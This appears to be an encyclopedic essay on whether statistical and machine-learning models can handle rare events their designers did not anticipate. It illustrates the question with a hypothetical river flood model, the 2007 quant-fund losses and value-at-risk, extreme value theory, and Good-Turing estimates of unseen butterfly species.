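# Known unknowns and unknown unknowns: can a model handle rare events its designers did not anticipate?

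## What it means for a model to anticipate an event

Before a statistical or machine-learning model learns anything, its builders decide what inputs and outputs it can have, which patterns it can choose among, and what counts as a good fit to data. Some rare events fall within those decisions, so the model can give them a probability even if they have never happened, but others fall outside. People who work on risk, engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) call an uncertainty that the model includes a *known unknown*, and a possibility that it leaves out an *unknown unknown*. They disagree on whether any model can cope with an event that its builders left out, and on whether to blame a model's failure on how it learned or on what its builders assumed about the problem.

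### One river, three kinds of event

The builders' decisions make up the model's *specification*, which has three parts. The first is the outcome space, the range of inputs and results that the model can represent. The second is the family of candidate models, usually a set of probability distributions, that learning selects from. The third is the objective, the score used to select a candidate, such as how probable it makes the existing data.

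An engineer in an imaginary river town has records of the highest water level at one gauge in each of fifty years. The engineer specifies that the outcome is a height in metres, that heights follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with some mean and spread, and that the best curve is the one that makes the fifty recorded heights most probable. The fitted curve has a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of half a metre.

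A year that peaks at 3.4 metres is both specified and seen. The record contains several such years, and the model's probability for another is based on them.

A 5-metre year is an *unseen event*, meaning that the specification allows it but the record contains none. The engineer can still estimate its probability by extrapolation, which means following the curve past the last observation into its thin outer end, the tail. The fitted bell curve gives about one year in 32,000, but that number comes almost entirely from the choice of curve. The Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that hydrologists often use for yearly maxima, gives about one year in 300 with the same mean and spread.

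Now suppose the river cuts a new channel upstream of the gauge and enters the town from behind. The gauge, the model's only source of data, reads 2.5 metres, as it might in a dry year. Nothing in the model's specification represents a flood by this route, so the model assigns it no probability, not even a tiny one. This flood is an unknown unknown, while the uncertain heights, including 5 metres, are known unknowns.

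*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, calls a model misspecified when the true process P is not among the candidates, P ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters and Θ for all the values they may take. An event that is rare under the model and occurs at its predicted rate is a successful prediction. The review's example is the merger of two black holes, which detectors pick up about as rarely as theory predicts. The definition of misspecification does not separate known unknowns from unknown unknowns, since it covers both the engineer's wrong curve and the missing channel. These two errors need different repairs, which is a good reason to distinguish them.

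### Knight, Savage and Rumsfeld

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew an early and influential distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain why profit exists. He argued that a business does not need to foresee particular events if it knows every possible outcome and the probability of each. Over many ventures, the losses average out and become a cost like any other, so profit must have another source. Knight separated probabilities that can be computed from general principles, as with a die, from those that must be counted from a group of similar cases, as with fires in buildings. His third category was estimates, which people make when no valid group of similar cases exists, as when a manufacturer decides whether to expand a factory. Knight used "risk" for what can be measured and "uncertainty" for what cannot, which economists now call Knightian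 uncertainty.

Knightian uncertainty differs from unknown unknowns, though writers often conflate them. Knight's manufacturer knows that the new factory may or may not pay, but has no trustworthy probability for either outcome. Knight gave unknown unknowns a single sentence, in which he added to his list of factors occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

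The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the basis of what economists call Bayesian decision theory, starts from a list of the relevant states of the world. A person whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as though she had a probability for every state on the list and maximised her expected gain. Savage called a problem of manageable size a "small world", and *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) points out that he thought it "preposterous" to use the theory anywhere else. On Binmore's account, this is because the theory requires only consistency, and to reach it a person has to examine in advance every piece of information that might arrive, check what she would then believe, and adjust her first hunches until they all agree. Nobody can do that for science at large, and Binmore remarks that no one would fault Newton for not considering that a photon might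 be in two places at once.

A small world can be harmless. The engineer's model treats a muddy 3-metre flood and a clear one as the same state, and is no less useful for it. Savage was mainly thinking of this kind of merging, which he distinguished from leaving states out altogether, as happened with the new channel in the engineer's model.

Milton Friedman thought Knight's distinction invalid. In his textbook *Price Theory* he took Savage's side, as he understood it, and held that economists may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability. On this view, someone who refuses a bet at one price and takes it at another has revealed a probability by her conduct, even if she says she doesn't know the odds. Knight had already conceded much of this. He wrote that people express their opinions as fractions and feel toward them as they do toward any other probability,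 but he denied that these fractions had any basis.

Friedman's point seems strong against the idea that people cannot act under Knightian uncertainty. It applies much less to unknown unknowns, because nobody can offer or refuse a bet on an event that no one has thought of. The engineer could reserve two per cent for "anything else", which would be a reason to keep some money back but would not help in choosing between a higher wall and a better drain.

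The vocabulary of knowns and unknowns became famous in early 2002, when a journalist asked Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, about reports that found no link between Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. In his reply, which he reprints in his memoir *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld distinguished known unknowns from "the ones we don't know we don't know". Engineers in the American aerospace and defence industries had by then spoken of "unknown unknowns", or "unk-unks", for decades, meaning problems that no line in a project's budget covers. Both uses concern what people know, whereas in AI the terms came to describe what a program contains.

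### Dietterich's definition and the potato in the tailpipe

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made that transfer in his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as aspects that the system's models do not capture. Until the mid-1980s, he writes, AI researchers worked on chess, theorem proving and toy worlds of blocks, where every fact was available and any doubt could be resolved with more computing. From about 1980 they also learned to handle known unknowns by defining a joint probability distribution over the uncertain variables and updating it with observations. Dietterich thought in 2017 that a third period had begun, in which systems would have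 to act sensibly amid things that no one had modelled.

Dietterich gives two reasons for not trying to build a complete model of the world. The first is the *qualification problem*, an old name in AI for the fact that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to succeed. A car engine needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also needs there to be no potato in the tailpipe, and the list has no end. (The related ramification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's consequences.) The second reason is that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could build it. As a rough rule of learning theory, a learned model's error rate rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and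 correct model of the world.

The rule about complexity is only rough, since very large neural networks often generalise better than a simple ratio of this kind would suggest. The qualification problem is sound, but it establishes only that the list of causes is endless, and a short list of outcomes can still be complete. A builder can therefore sometimes provide for an event without imagining it. A driver who allows for "the engine does not start" has covered the potato without thinking of it, and will call a mechanic. The town's engineer could likewise have specified "the town floods, by whatever route" as an outcome. The new channel would then have been a known unknown at that coarse level, although such an outcome does not indicate where the water will come from.

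### Unknown to whom?

An event can be unknown to the engineers, to the complete system, or to one learned component inside it. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Madala and Do, illustrates these cases with a self-driving car. A network trained only to find traffic signs cannot recognize a pedestrian, but the car may have another network that can, in which case pedestrians are unknown to the component but not to the car. If the builders never trained the car for snow because snow is improbable where it drives, the car will be unable to handle a freak snowfall, even though the builders could easily have described one. A pedestrian in a reflective costume may be something the engineers themselves had never considered.

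Madala and Do also note that learned components generalise, and so may respond correctly to things that the engineers never thought of. In one sense, then, the claim that models handle only what their designers foresaw is plainly false. A curve over heights covers a peak of 4.37 metres even if nobody imagined that height. A camera-based network accepts any arrangement of pixels, so almost any visible scene is a permitted input. Specifications more often omit possible answers than possible inputs. Dietterich's stream-insect classifier, for example, had 54 possible answers and none for a twig.

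Some machine-learning papers use "unknown unknown" in a different sense, and results about one sense do not carry over to the other. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines a known unknown as a case that the model gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown as one it gets wrong with high confidence. In the paper's example, the training pictures show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. A model can separate the two classes perfectly by colour, so it may ignore noses and whiskers and then confidently label a white dog a cat, even though "dog" was an available answer. In this section's terms, the white dog is an unseen event, so in this example at least, the paper's methods for finding confident errors are methods for finding unseen events.

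The border can also shift while the specification stays the same. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues explain that cosmologists often estimate a galaxy's distance from its colours, and calibrate the estimate on a smaller sample with precisely measured distances. They know the estimate is approximate and allow for error, but if the sample has too many bright, nearby galaxies, that allowance is itself wrong, and they may not find out. The engineer's 5-metre year is a similar case, because the event was listed but the figure given for it was wrong by a factor of a hundred.

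### Assumptions, methods and inductive bias

Some failures attributed to the builders' assumptions involve no machine learning. In 1998 two teams set out to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. Their model had no term for acceleration. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues use this example to argue that misspecification is a general problem in physical modelling, not a consequence of machine learning. They acknowledge that machine learning can make the problem worse, because a learned model may pick up correlations that predict well but miss the causes behind them. It may then fail on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike anything that the source of its training examples tends to produce.

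The case against the method starts with optimisation. Most learning is a search for whatever scores best on the objective, and Dietterich observes that the best score often lies at the edge of what the constraints permit, where the model is most likely to be wrong. He says biological evolution has no objective to maximise. It preserves whatever survived, and it maintains varied populations, spare metabolic pathways and second copies of genes. Joel Lehman and colleagues have since made a similar criticism of the formal framework of machine learning. The comparison with evolution needs some care, since most species that ever lived are extinct. Dietterich's wording also partly supports the other side, because he writes that optimisation is fragile because it assumes the objective is correct, and somebody made that assumption.

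A model may also fail on rare events because of its training data. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, list forms in which a car may meet a stop sign: tilted, half hidden, displayed on an LED panel, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, in which case the driver should disregard it. Each is rare, but together they are common enough to matter. They wrote that driving systems trained on petabytes of road data still failed on such cases, and inferred that large datasets were not enough by themselves, though this was a judgment about the systems of 2021. Their proposed remedies included more data, chosen to be unusual, so they still thought coverage mattered.

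Some theorists would reject the contrast between method and assumptions. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many patterns, so a learning method must prefer some to others before it can predict anything new. This preference, called its *inductive bias*, amounts to an assumption about the world, no matter who introduced it.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, makes this thought precise. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and the training data give the answers for two of them. There are four possible combinations of answers for the other two. Any pair of guesses is entirely right for one combination, half right for two, and entirely wrong for one. Every learner therefore has an average score of one half, including one that tosses a coin. Wolpert proved more generally that every learning method has the same expected error on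 inputs outside the training set, when averaged with equal weight over all possible rules linking inputs to answers.

Some methods can still be better than others, and learning from data can still work, although people sometimes take the theorem to show otherwise. Nearly all the rules in that average have no pattern, and there is little reason to think that rivers or dogs follow rules drawn evenly from the whole set. Where similar inputs tend to have similar answers, a method biased toward smooth patterns will do measurably better than one with the opposite bias. The theorem also holds the lists of inputs and answers fixed, so it applies to events on the lists that the model has not seen, but not to events missing from the lists.

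The remaining part of the objection, that success always needs a match between a bias and a problem, seems right, but it does not make the contrast unsound. Two methods that work from the same specification and data can still perform very differently on the same rare event, and it is useful to know when they do.

### Assigning the blame

Each possible cause of the failure can be tested separately. If another learning method succeeds with the same specification and data, the original method was at fault. If the same method succeeds after the builders change their assumptions, the assumptions were at fault. If the same method and specification succeed with broader training data, the original data were at fault.

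Suppose the true rate of 5-metre years in the invented town is one in 300. Each row below changes one thing in the engineer's original model.

| Change | Estimated chance of a 5-metre year |
|---|---|
| None: best-fitting bell curve, fifty years of records | about 1 in 32,000 |
| Method: average over all plausible means and spreads instead of keeping the best pair | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Data: one 5-metre year joins the record | about 1 in 3,600 |
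| Assumptions: a Gumbel curve with the same mean and spread replaces the bell curve | about 1 in 300 |

A more cautious method and an actual 5-metre flood in the data each improve the estimate, but each still leaves it more than ten times too low. Only the new curve corrects it, so the error comes from the assumptions. None of the four models assigns any probability to the new channel.

Real cases are rarely this clear. The averaging in the second row needs a prior, which is a starting weight for each mean and spread. Some statisticians count the prior as part of the method, while others count it as an assumption about rivers. The design of a neural network raises the same problem. A specification includes the outcomes, candidates and objective that the builders fixed before learning began, and this definition settles some of these disputes but not all. Developers also tend to change the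 method, data and objective together between versions of a system, so an improvement doesn't show which of the changes helped.

Sometimes more than one repair works. Adding white dogs to the training set would probably fix the classifier that sorts by colour, and so might using a learning method that gives weight to noses. If both repairs work, it is reasonable to conclude that the failure required both the gap in the data and a method that would rely on colour alone.

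Hindsight is a bigger problem. Once the river has cut a new channel, the engineer can add "new channel" to the list of outcomes, and the revised model will handle the next one. Taken literally, the test then implies that the assumptions were at fault. But this is weak evidence, because almost any failure can be fixed if the builders may add the event to the model afterwards. A repair is better evidence when the people who made it did not have that event in mind, as when an engineer had specified flooding by any route without thinking of a new channel.

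It is also possible that nothing failed. If floods really reach 5 metres in one year out of 300, about 15 per cent of fifty-year stretches will contain at least one such year, so a single 5-metre flood is little evidence against the Gumbel curve. Under the bell curve, about one stretch in 600 would contain one.

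## Bank risk models and the market losses of August 2007

Like the river engineer, a bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies must use past records to estimate the chance of something worse, and it faces this problem every day with its trading losses. In August 2007, investment funds that relied on statistical models took losses that the models had treated as practically impossible. The models failed partly because they used a badly chosen tail, and partly because they did not represent the fact that many funds held the same shares and might sell them at the same time.

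### How a bank computes value at risk

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a set of investments should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. Goldman Sachs' *2007 Annual Report* gives the bank's average one-day VaR for that year as $138 million, at a 95 per cent confidence level. On an average day, the model estimated a one-in-twenty chance that trading results would fall at least $138 million below expectations.

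Banks commonly compute VaR in one of two ways. In the first, the bank takes the price changes of, say, the last 500 trading days, calculates how much its current investments would gain or lose under each day's changes, and ranks the 500 results. The 25th-worst is roughly the 95 per cent VaR. In the second, the bank assumes that gains and losses follow a bell curve, estimates the standard deviation (σ, or "sigma") from past data, and multiplies it by 1.645, because 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean.

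Goldman used historical data and generally gave recent days more weight, so a calm period lowered its estimates. It also assumed that losses in one market would coincide with gains in another. Its average VaRs for interest rates, shares, currencies and commodities add up to $234 million, and this assumption reduced the total by $96 million.

Judged by how often losses exceeded the VaR, the model did well in 2007. This happened on ten days, when twelve or thirteen would be expected in a year of about 250 trading days. But a 95 per cent VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it will be, so two banks with the same VaR can face very different losses on their ten worst days. Goldman Sachs warned its shareholders that a single day's shortfall could be far larger than the reported VaR.

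### Twenty-five standard deviations

The famous losses occurred in Global Equity Opportunities (GEO), a fund that Goldman managed for investors, separate from the bank's own trading book. GEO used computer models to buy some shares and *short* others, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Euromoney's *AI market round up* reported that by mid-August the fund had fallen 30 per cent for the year, all of it in the week of 6 August. Goldman and several outside investors then put in $3 billion.

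David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said the firm had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-year event. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur if daily gains and losses followed a bell curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations would occur on about one trading day in 44, and a loss of at least five about once in 13,900 years. At eight standard deviations, the expected wait is 6.4 trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. At 25, it is 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, and such a loss on a given day is about as likely as winning a national lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

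The economist John Kay reports that Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, later made a similar claim, calling the Swiss franc's jump in 2015 a "20-plus standard deviation" occurrence. Switzerland's central bank had been holding the franc down against the euro, and the franc rose sharply when it stopped. Anyone calculating the standard deviation would have used data from the period when that policy kept the exchange rate stable.

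### A better tail

Dowd and colleagues considered the defence that real losses have *fat tails*, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. They replied that the probabilities were so small that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. This is true of their numbers, but the fat tails that statisticians often fit to share prices move it more than 130 places.

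Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such tails, offers a way to estimate the chance of a rare loss without choosing a curve for ordinary days. The statistician picks a high threshold u and studies only the losses X that exceed it. A theorem that James Pickands, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved in the 1970s states that, for a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

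P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the size of the excess, β sets its scale, and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins. When ξ is positive, the far tail shrinks approximately as a power of the loss, and 1/ξ is the *tail exponent*. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve, and when ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

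The theorem holds only if the tail is regular enough that the distribution of the excesses approaches a fixed shape as the threshold rises. Most textbook distributions meet this condition, but not all do. The result is also a limit, so a bank cannot use it to determine how high its threshold needs to be. And because the theorem concerns one fixed distribution, a bank that estimates ξ and β from past losses must also assume that those losses came from a single process, with at most weak dependence between one day and the next, and that the same process will operate tomorrow.

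Suppose a loss above 5 units occurs once in 1,000 trading days and the tail exponent is 3, so ξ is 1/3. For a pure power law, β is then 5/3, and the chance that a loss above 5 units also exceeds 25 is (1 + 4)⁻³, or 1 in 125. A loss above 25 units should therefore occur once in 125,000 trading days, or about 500 years. If one unit is one standard deviation, the two curves compare as follows.

| Loss larger than | Bell curve: once in | Tail exponent 3: once in |
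|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 13,900 years | 4 years |
| 10 units | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 32 years |
| 25 units | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 500 years |

The history of share prices fits the right-hand column much better. CFA Institute's *Fact File* (2012) gives the daily standard deviation of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as 0.98 per cent between 1950 and 2012. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index, which covers fewer companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. If one unit is 1 per cent, a fall of that size should happen about once in 370 years under the fat-tailed curve.

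A loss of this kind is also evidence about whether the curve is right. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former options trader Nassim Taleb recalls that partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, excused their losses as a "10 sigma" event. Taleb answers with Bayes' rule. Someone might be so sure of the bell curve that she gives the fat-tailed curve in the table only one chance in a million. After a single 10-unit loss, she should give the bell curve about 6 chances in 100 trillion. She compared only two curves, so the result doesn't prove the fat-tailed curve right, but it does rule out bad luck under the bell curve.

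### A fund simulated from public data

Goldman never published the calculation behind Viniar's figure, but in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated a similar type of fund. They used a simple rule that buys stocks that did worse than average the previous day and shorts those that did better. The rule makes money when prices that have moved too far come back. With N stocks, the amount held in stock i is −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N, where Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day and Rₘ is the average across all N. The amounts sum to zero, so a rise or fall of the whole market should have little effect.

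The strategy, applied to several thousand American stocks, lost 6.85 per cent over the three days from 7 to 9 August, then gained 5.92 per cent on the 10th. Khandani and Lo calculated that the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's daily standard deviation of 0.52 per cent in 2006.

The result depends heavily on the σ used. MSCI, which supplies risk models to fund managers, describes a simple model that forecasts each day's σ from a weighted average of earlier squared returns. The third column below applies such a model to the simulated strategy, starting from the 2006 value and giving the latest day a weight of 6 per cent, a common choice. The last column uses 1.68 per cent, the strategy's daily standard deviation in 2000, when the internet-stock boom ended.

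| Date and return | In σ of 2006 | In daily updated σ | In σ of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August: −1.16% | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| 8 August: −2.83% | −5.4 | −4.9 | −1.7 |
| 9 August: −2.86% | −5.5 | −3.2 | −1.7 |
| 10 August: +5.92% | +11.4 | +5.3 | +3.5 |

By the standard of 2000, the losses were ordinary for bad days. Nothing in the table comes near 25 standard deviations, which suggests that Viniar's number was so high in large part because σ came from unusually calm years, although GEO's actual positions may also have done worse than the simulated ones. In either case a large loss was a known unknown, because the models represented returns as numbers, and a return of −3 per cent, or even −30, was always possible.

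### Funds selling the same shares

A model that gave large losses a higher probability would have made these losses less surprising, but it would not have explained why they hit this type of fund and almost no other. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August. Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund or trading desk had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because it was losing money on mortgage-related investments, and sold the shares that were easiest to sell. Its sales pushed down the prices of the shares it had owned, and buying back the shares it had shorted pushed their prices up. Other funds with similar positions lost money, so they reduced those positions too, which moved prices further in the same direction. When the selling stopped, most of the price changes reversed.

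The funds held similar positions because they used similar models. They studied the same price histories, found the same profitable patterns, and in many cases bought their risk models from the same few suppliers. As funds put more money into trades based on these patterns, the profit from each trade shrank. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day before costs in 1995 and only 0.13 per cent in 2007. To match the strategy's 1998 return in 2006, a fund would have needed nearly $8 of positions, long and short combined, for every dollar of its own capital. At that level of borrowing, the strategy would have lost slightly more than a quarter of its capital in three days in August 2007, then gained 24 per cent on the fourth if the manager had stuck with it.

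The same paper uses an imaginary strategy to show that the losses had little to do with the quality of the models. Suppose many funds buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one. If one large fund liquidates its positions quickly, all the others lose money, and how much they lose depends on the size and speed of the liquidation.

Khandani and Lo call their account tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. Some later evidence supports it. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to trace the selling to a short burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, after which traders who normally take the other side of such sales temporarily withdrew. In a statement at the time, Goldman Sachs (2007) blamed "overlapping trades" as well as rising volatility and correlations. According to Euromoney,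 GEO gained 16 per cent by the end of the quarter, as one would expect if forced sales had pushed prices away from their usual relations.

The comparison with a river fails here because a river does not rise when several towns adopt the same flood model. The funds' data came from a market in which fewer people traded on the patterns, and the funds changed that market by trading on them. Khandani and Lo conclude that standard tools such as VaR no longer hold once a strategy is so popular that liquidating it changes its risk. They add that estimates based on a historical record cannot reflect an extreme event missing from that record. This is true of an event that arises in a new way, but not of extreme events in general, because a fitted tail extends past the largest recorded loss.

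The losses also came on consecutive days, but simple risk calculations treat days as independent. That assumption seems least accurate for extreme losses. *Critical Market Crashes* lists the 14 largest continuous declines of the Dow Jones index in the twentieth century, and nine of them lasted four days or more. In the October 1987 decline, the index fell by 3.8, 2.4, 4.6 and then 22.6 per cent on consecutive trading days.

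### Taleb's objections and the replies

Taleb calls the underlying mistake the *ludic fallacy*, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. It means treating uncertainty in the world like uncertainty at a gaming table. In *The Black Swan* (2007) he describes a casino that had guarded itself carefully against cheats and lucky gamblers. Its biggest losses came from events unrelated to gambling, such as a tiger mauling the star of its stage show and an employee failing for years to file required tax forms.

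A casino game has a complete list of outcomes with probabilities that anyone can compute, which makes it risk in Knight's sense, and the number of people betting does not affect the dice. Markets have no such list or probabilities, and the bets people place move prices. If Taleb is right, a risk manager who replaces the bell curve with a fat-tailed one improves the model but still treats the market like a casino game. The events of August 2007 support him on this point, because a curve fitted to past returns does not include the other funds' holdings.

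Taleb also has a narrower, mathematical objection to the better die. The example above assumes an exponent of 3, but nobody knows the exact value. Suppose instead that 2 and 4 are equally likely. The average is still 3, but the chance that a loss above 5 units also exceeds 25 becomes the average of 1/25 and 1/625, or about 1 in 48. The expected wait for such a loss falls from 500 years to about 190. For a loss above 100 units, using the average exponent underestimates the chance by a factor of ten. Taleb (2012), in *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, proves that for large enough losses, the lowest possible exponent determines how fast the probability falls as losses grow, however unlikely that exponent is. Errors in the exponent therefore do not cancel out, and a risk manager who uses only the average will tend to underestimate extreme losses.

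The proof is sound, but "far enough out" can mean very large losses. If exponent 2 has a probability of only 1 per cent and exponent 3 has the rest, the estimate for a 25-unit loss rises by 4 per cent, and the lower exponent does not dominate until losses reach about 500 units. Extreme-value statisticians can also reply that a competent analysis reports a range for ξ, and that averaging over this range, as Taleb recommends, is standard statistics. They had also addressed part of the problem of changing markets. In 2000 Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey published a method that first forecasts each day's σ from recent returns and then fits a generalized Pareto tail to the residuals.

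Risk managers make the more practical defence that VaR was never meant to work alone. The economist Philippe Jorion, who debated VaR with Taleb in 1997, thought it was useful mainly because it made firms examine their risks in an orderly way. Goldman Sachs told shareholders that VaR works best when markets do not change suddenly and fundamentally. The bank also limited the size of its positions and used stress tests, which estimate the loss in an imagined event such as a steep fall in share prices. This is a fair answer to the charge that banks mistook VaR for a complete account of risk, but a weaker one to the ludic fallacy, because a stress test can include only events that somebody has imagined.

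Taleb's remedy is to arrange investments so that no single loss can be ruinous, which makes the exact probability of a loss matter less. Goldman did something similar after the losses. *Goldman Sachs acts to support troubled fund* reports that GEO reduced its borrowing, cutting its positions from six times its capital to 3.5 times. A market move that cost the fund 30 per cent at the old level would cost it about 17.5 per cent at the new one, regardless of what caused the move.

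### What each repair would have fixed

Suppose first that the bank keeps its bell curve and data but averages over possible values of σ instead of using the best estimate. *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) shows that uncertainty about σ, and about the size of that uncertainty, is enough to fatten the tail of a bell curve. If σ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 units, a loss above 5 units is expected once in about 4,700 days, compared with once in 3.5 million days if σ is exactly 1. But the expected wait for a loss above 25 units is still around 10⁶⁰ years, so this more cautious method does not account for the losses of August 2007.

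Using older data would have helped more. With the σ of 2000, the simulated strategy's worst days are unremarkable even under a bell curve. The same change would reduce Viniar's 25 standard deviations to about eight, but under a bell curve a loss that large would still not be expected within the lifetime of the universe. Only a different curve reduces the expected wait for such a loss to centuries, so the models failed to anticipate the size of the losses mostly because of their assumptions, including the assumption that recent calm would last.

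The simultaneous selling is harder to classify. The funds' models left out other funds' holdings, which is a specification fault, but including them would have required data that hedge funds keep secret. The danger was already known, because forced sales had helped to destroy Long-Term Capital Management nine years earlier. But that crisis barely affected the strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated, which lost 1.62 per cent on its worst day in August and September 1998. To find a precedent, a fund would have had to look beyond its own kind of trading to bond trading.

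One warning did not depend on hindsight. In 2004, Lo and two colleagues proposed that when a fund's return in one month helps predict its return in the next, the fund probably holds assets that are hard to sell quickly. By this measure, funds that bought and shorted shares had been getting less liquid since 2000. A manager who followed it would have had a reason to borrow less, but could not have used it to estimate when losses would come or how likely they were.

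Some funds may also have lost money without any failure in their risk models. Khandani and Lo compare their strategy to a gamble that pays $100,000 with a probability of 98 per cent and loses $1 million otherwise. On average it earns $78,000, and a person who understands the odds may reasonably accept it. If managers, investors and lenders all knew they were taking such a gamble, they had accepted the risk of losses like those of August 2007. But Goldman seems not to have known how large its gamble was, since Viniar said afterwards that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be".

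## Estimating the chance of a species never seen before

The risk models of 2007 made no allowance for an event that nobody had listed. Biologists face a milder version of this problem when they collect specimens, and they can measure it. In the early 1940s the naturalist Steven Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 9,031 butterflies from 620 species, according to R Documentation's *corbet* page. He caught 118 of those species only once, which suggested that he had missed many more. Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring.

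### Counting the species seen once

An easier first question is how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species. Alan Turing worked out the answer while breaking codes during the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 40 species appear in her collection exactly once. If she caught them all under the same conditions, each butterfly is equally likely to have been caught last. The last catch was a new species only if none of the other 999 belong to the same species, which is true of 40 butterflies. The chance that the last catch was new is therefore 40 in 1,000. The next catch also has about a 4 per cent chance of being new, because only one more butterfly comes before it than before the last catch.

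This is the Good–Turing estimate: the total probability of all unseen species, or *missing mass*, is roughly the number of species seen once divided by the number of catches. Algebra gives the same result. If species i makes up a share pᵢ of all butterflies, the chance that it is absent from the first n catches and appears in the next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n catches is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives the first, except for one factor of (1 − pᵢ), which is close to 1 for any species rare enough to have been missed. The collector does not need to know the shares, or even how many species exist. For Corbet the estimate is 118/9,031, or about 1.3 per cent.

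If that chance stayed constant, another 9,031 catches would bring 118 new species. The true figure should be lower, because each discovery leaves fewer species to find. Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, developed a general forecast. When a collection doubles in size, the forecast number of new species is the number seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Corbet's figures (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …) give 75, the answer Fisher gave him.

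Longer forecasts soon become unreliable. For t times as many additional catches, the kth term is multiplied by tᵏ. If the forecast covered four more years of trapping instead of two, the three species that Corbet had caught 24 times each would contribute about minus 50 million to it. Good and Toulmin warned that the estimate is generally useless without modification once the enlarged sample is more than twice the size of the original.

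The method can do well when the new sample is much smaller than the old one. Shakespeare's known works contain about 885,000 words, and 14,376 different words appear in them only once, so the estimated chance that his next word would be new is about 1.6 per cent. In 1985 a scholar announced that he had found an unknown Shakespeare poem of 429 words. By this estimate, the poem should contain seven words that appear nowhere else in Shakespeare, and the statisticians Ronald Thisted and Bradley Efron counted nine. Many scholars still doubt that Shakespeare wrote the poem, and a poem by another poet of the time might have passed the same test.

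All these figures hold only if future observations come from the same source as past ones. If Corbet had moved his traps to a mountain on another island, his 1.3 per cent would have meant little. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same species. If a collector classed butterflies by their exact wing markings, every specimen would be unique, and the formula would always put the chance of a new species at 100 per cent. Nor does the estimate show what the new thing will be or how much damage it will do. A bank could count the types of loss it had suffered only once and estimate a 4 per cent chance that its next loss would be of a new type, but it still would not know how much money to hold.

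### A slot for something new

The Good–Turing estimate uses no prior beliefs. Unseen species seem harder for Bayesians to handle, because the standard theory asks them to give every outcome a probability before the first observation. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, the mathematician Sandy Zabell (1992) distinguishes judging an event impossible from never having considered it. Someone who judged the event impossible has an old belief to revise, even if its probability was zero, whereas someone who never considered it has none.

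The logician Augustus De Morgan proposed a way out in 1838, which was to add one more category for species not yet observed. Zabell turns this into a procedure with an urn that, in its simplest form, starts with a single black ball. Anyone who draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. Anyone who draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. Each colour stands for a species, and drawing the black ball stands for a discovery. If each coloured ball has a weight of 1 and the black ball a weight of θ, then after n draws:

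P(a new species) = θ/(θ + n)

P(a species already seen k times) = k/(θ + n)

The number θ expresses how much novelty the observer expects, measured in observations. With θ = 1, the chance of something new after 1,000 catches is about one in a thousand. With θ = 42 it is 4 per cent, the same as the Good–Turing figure above. The observer doesn't have to name a new species, because she gives the whole category a probability. In that sense a new butterfly is a known unknown, like a flood "by whatever route".

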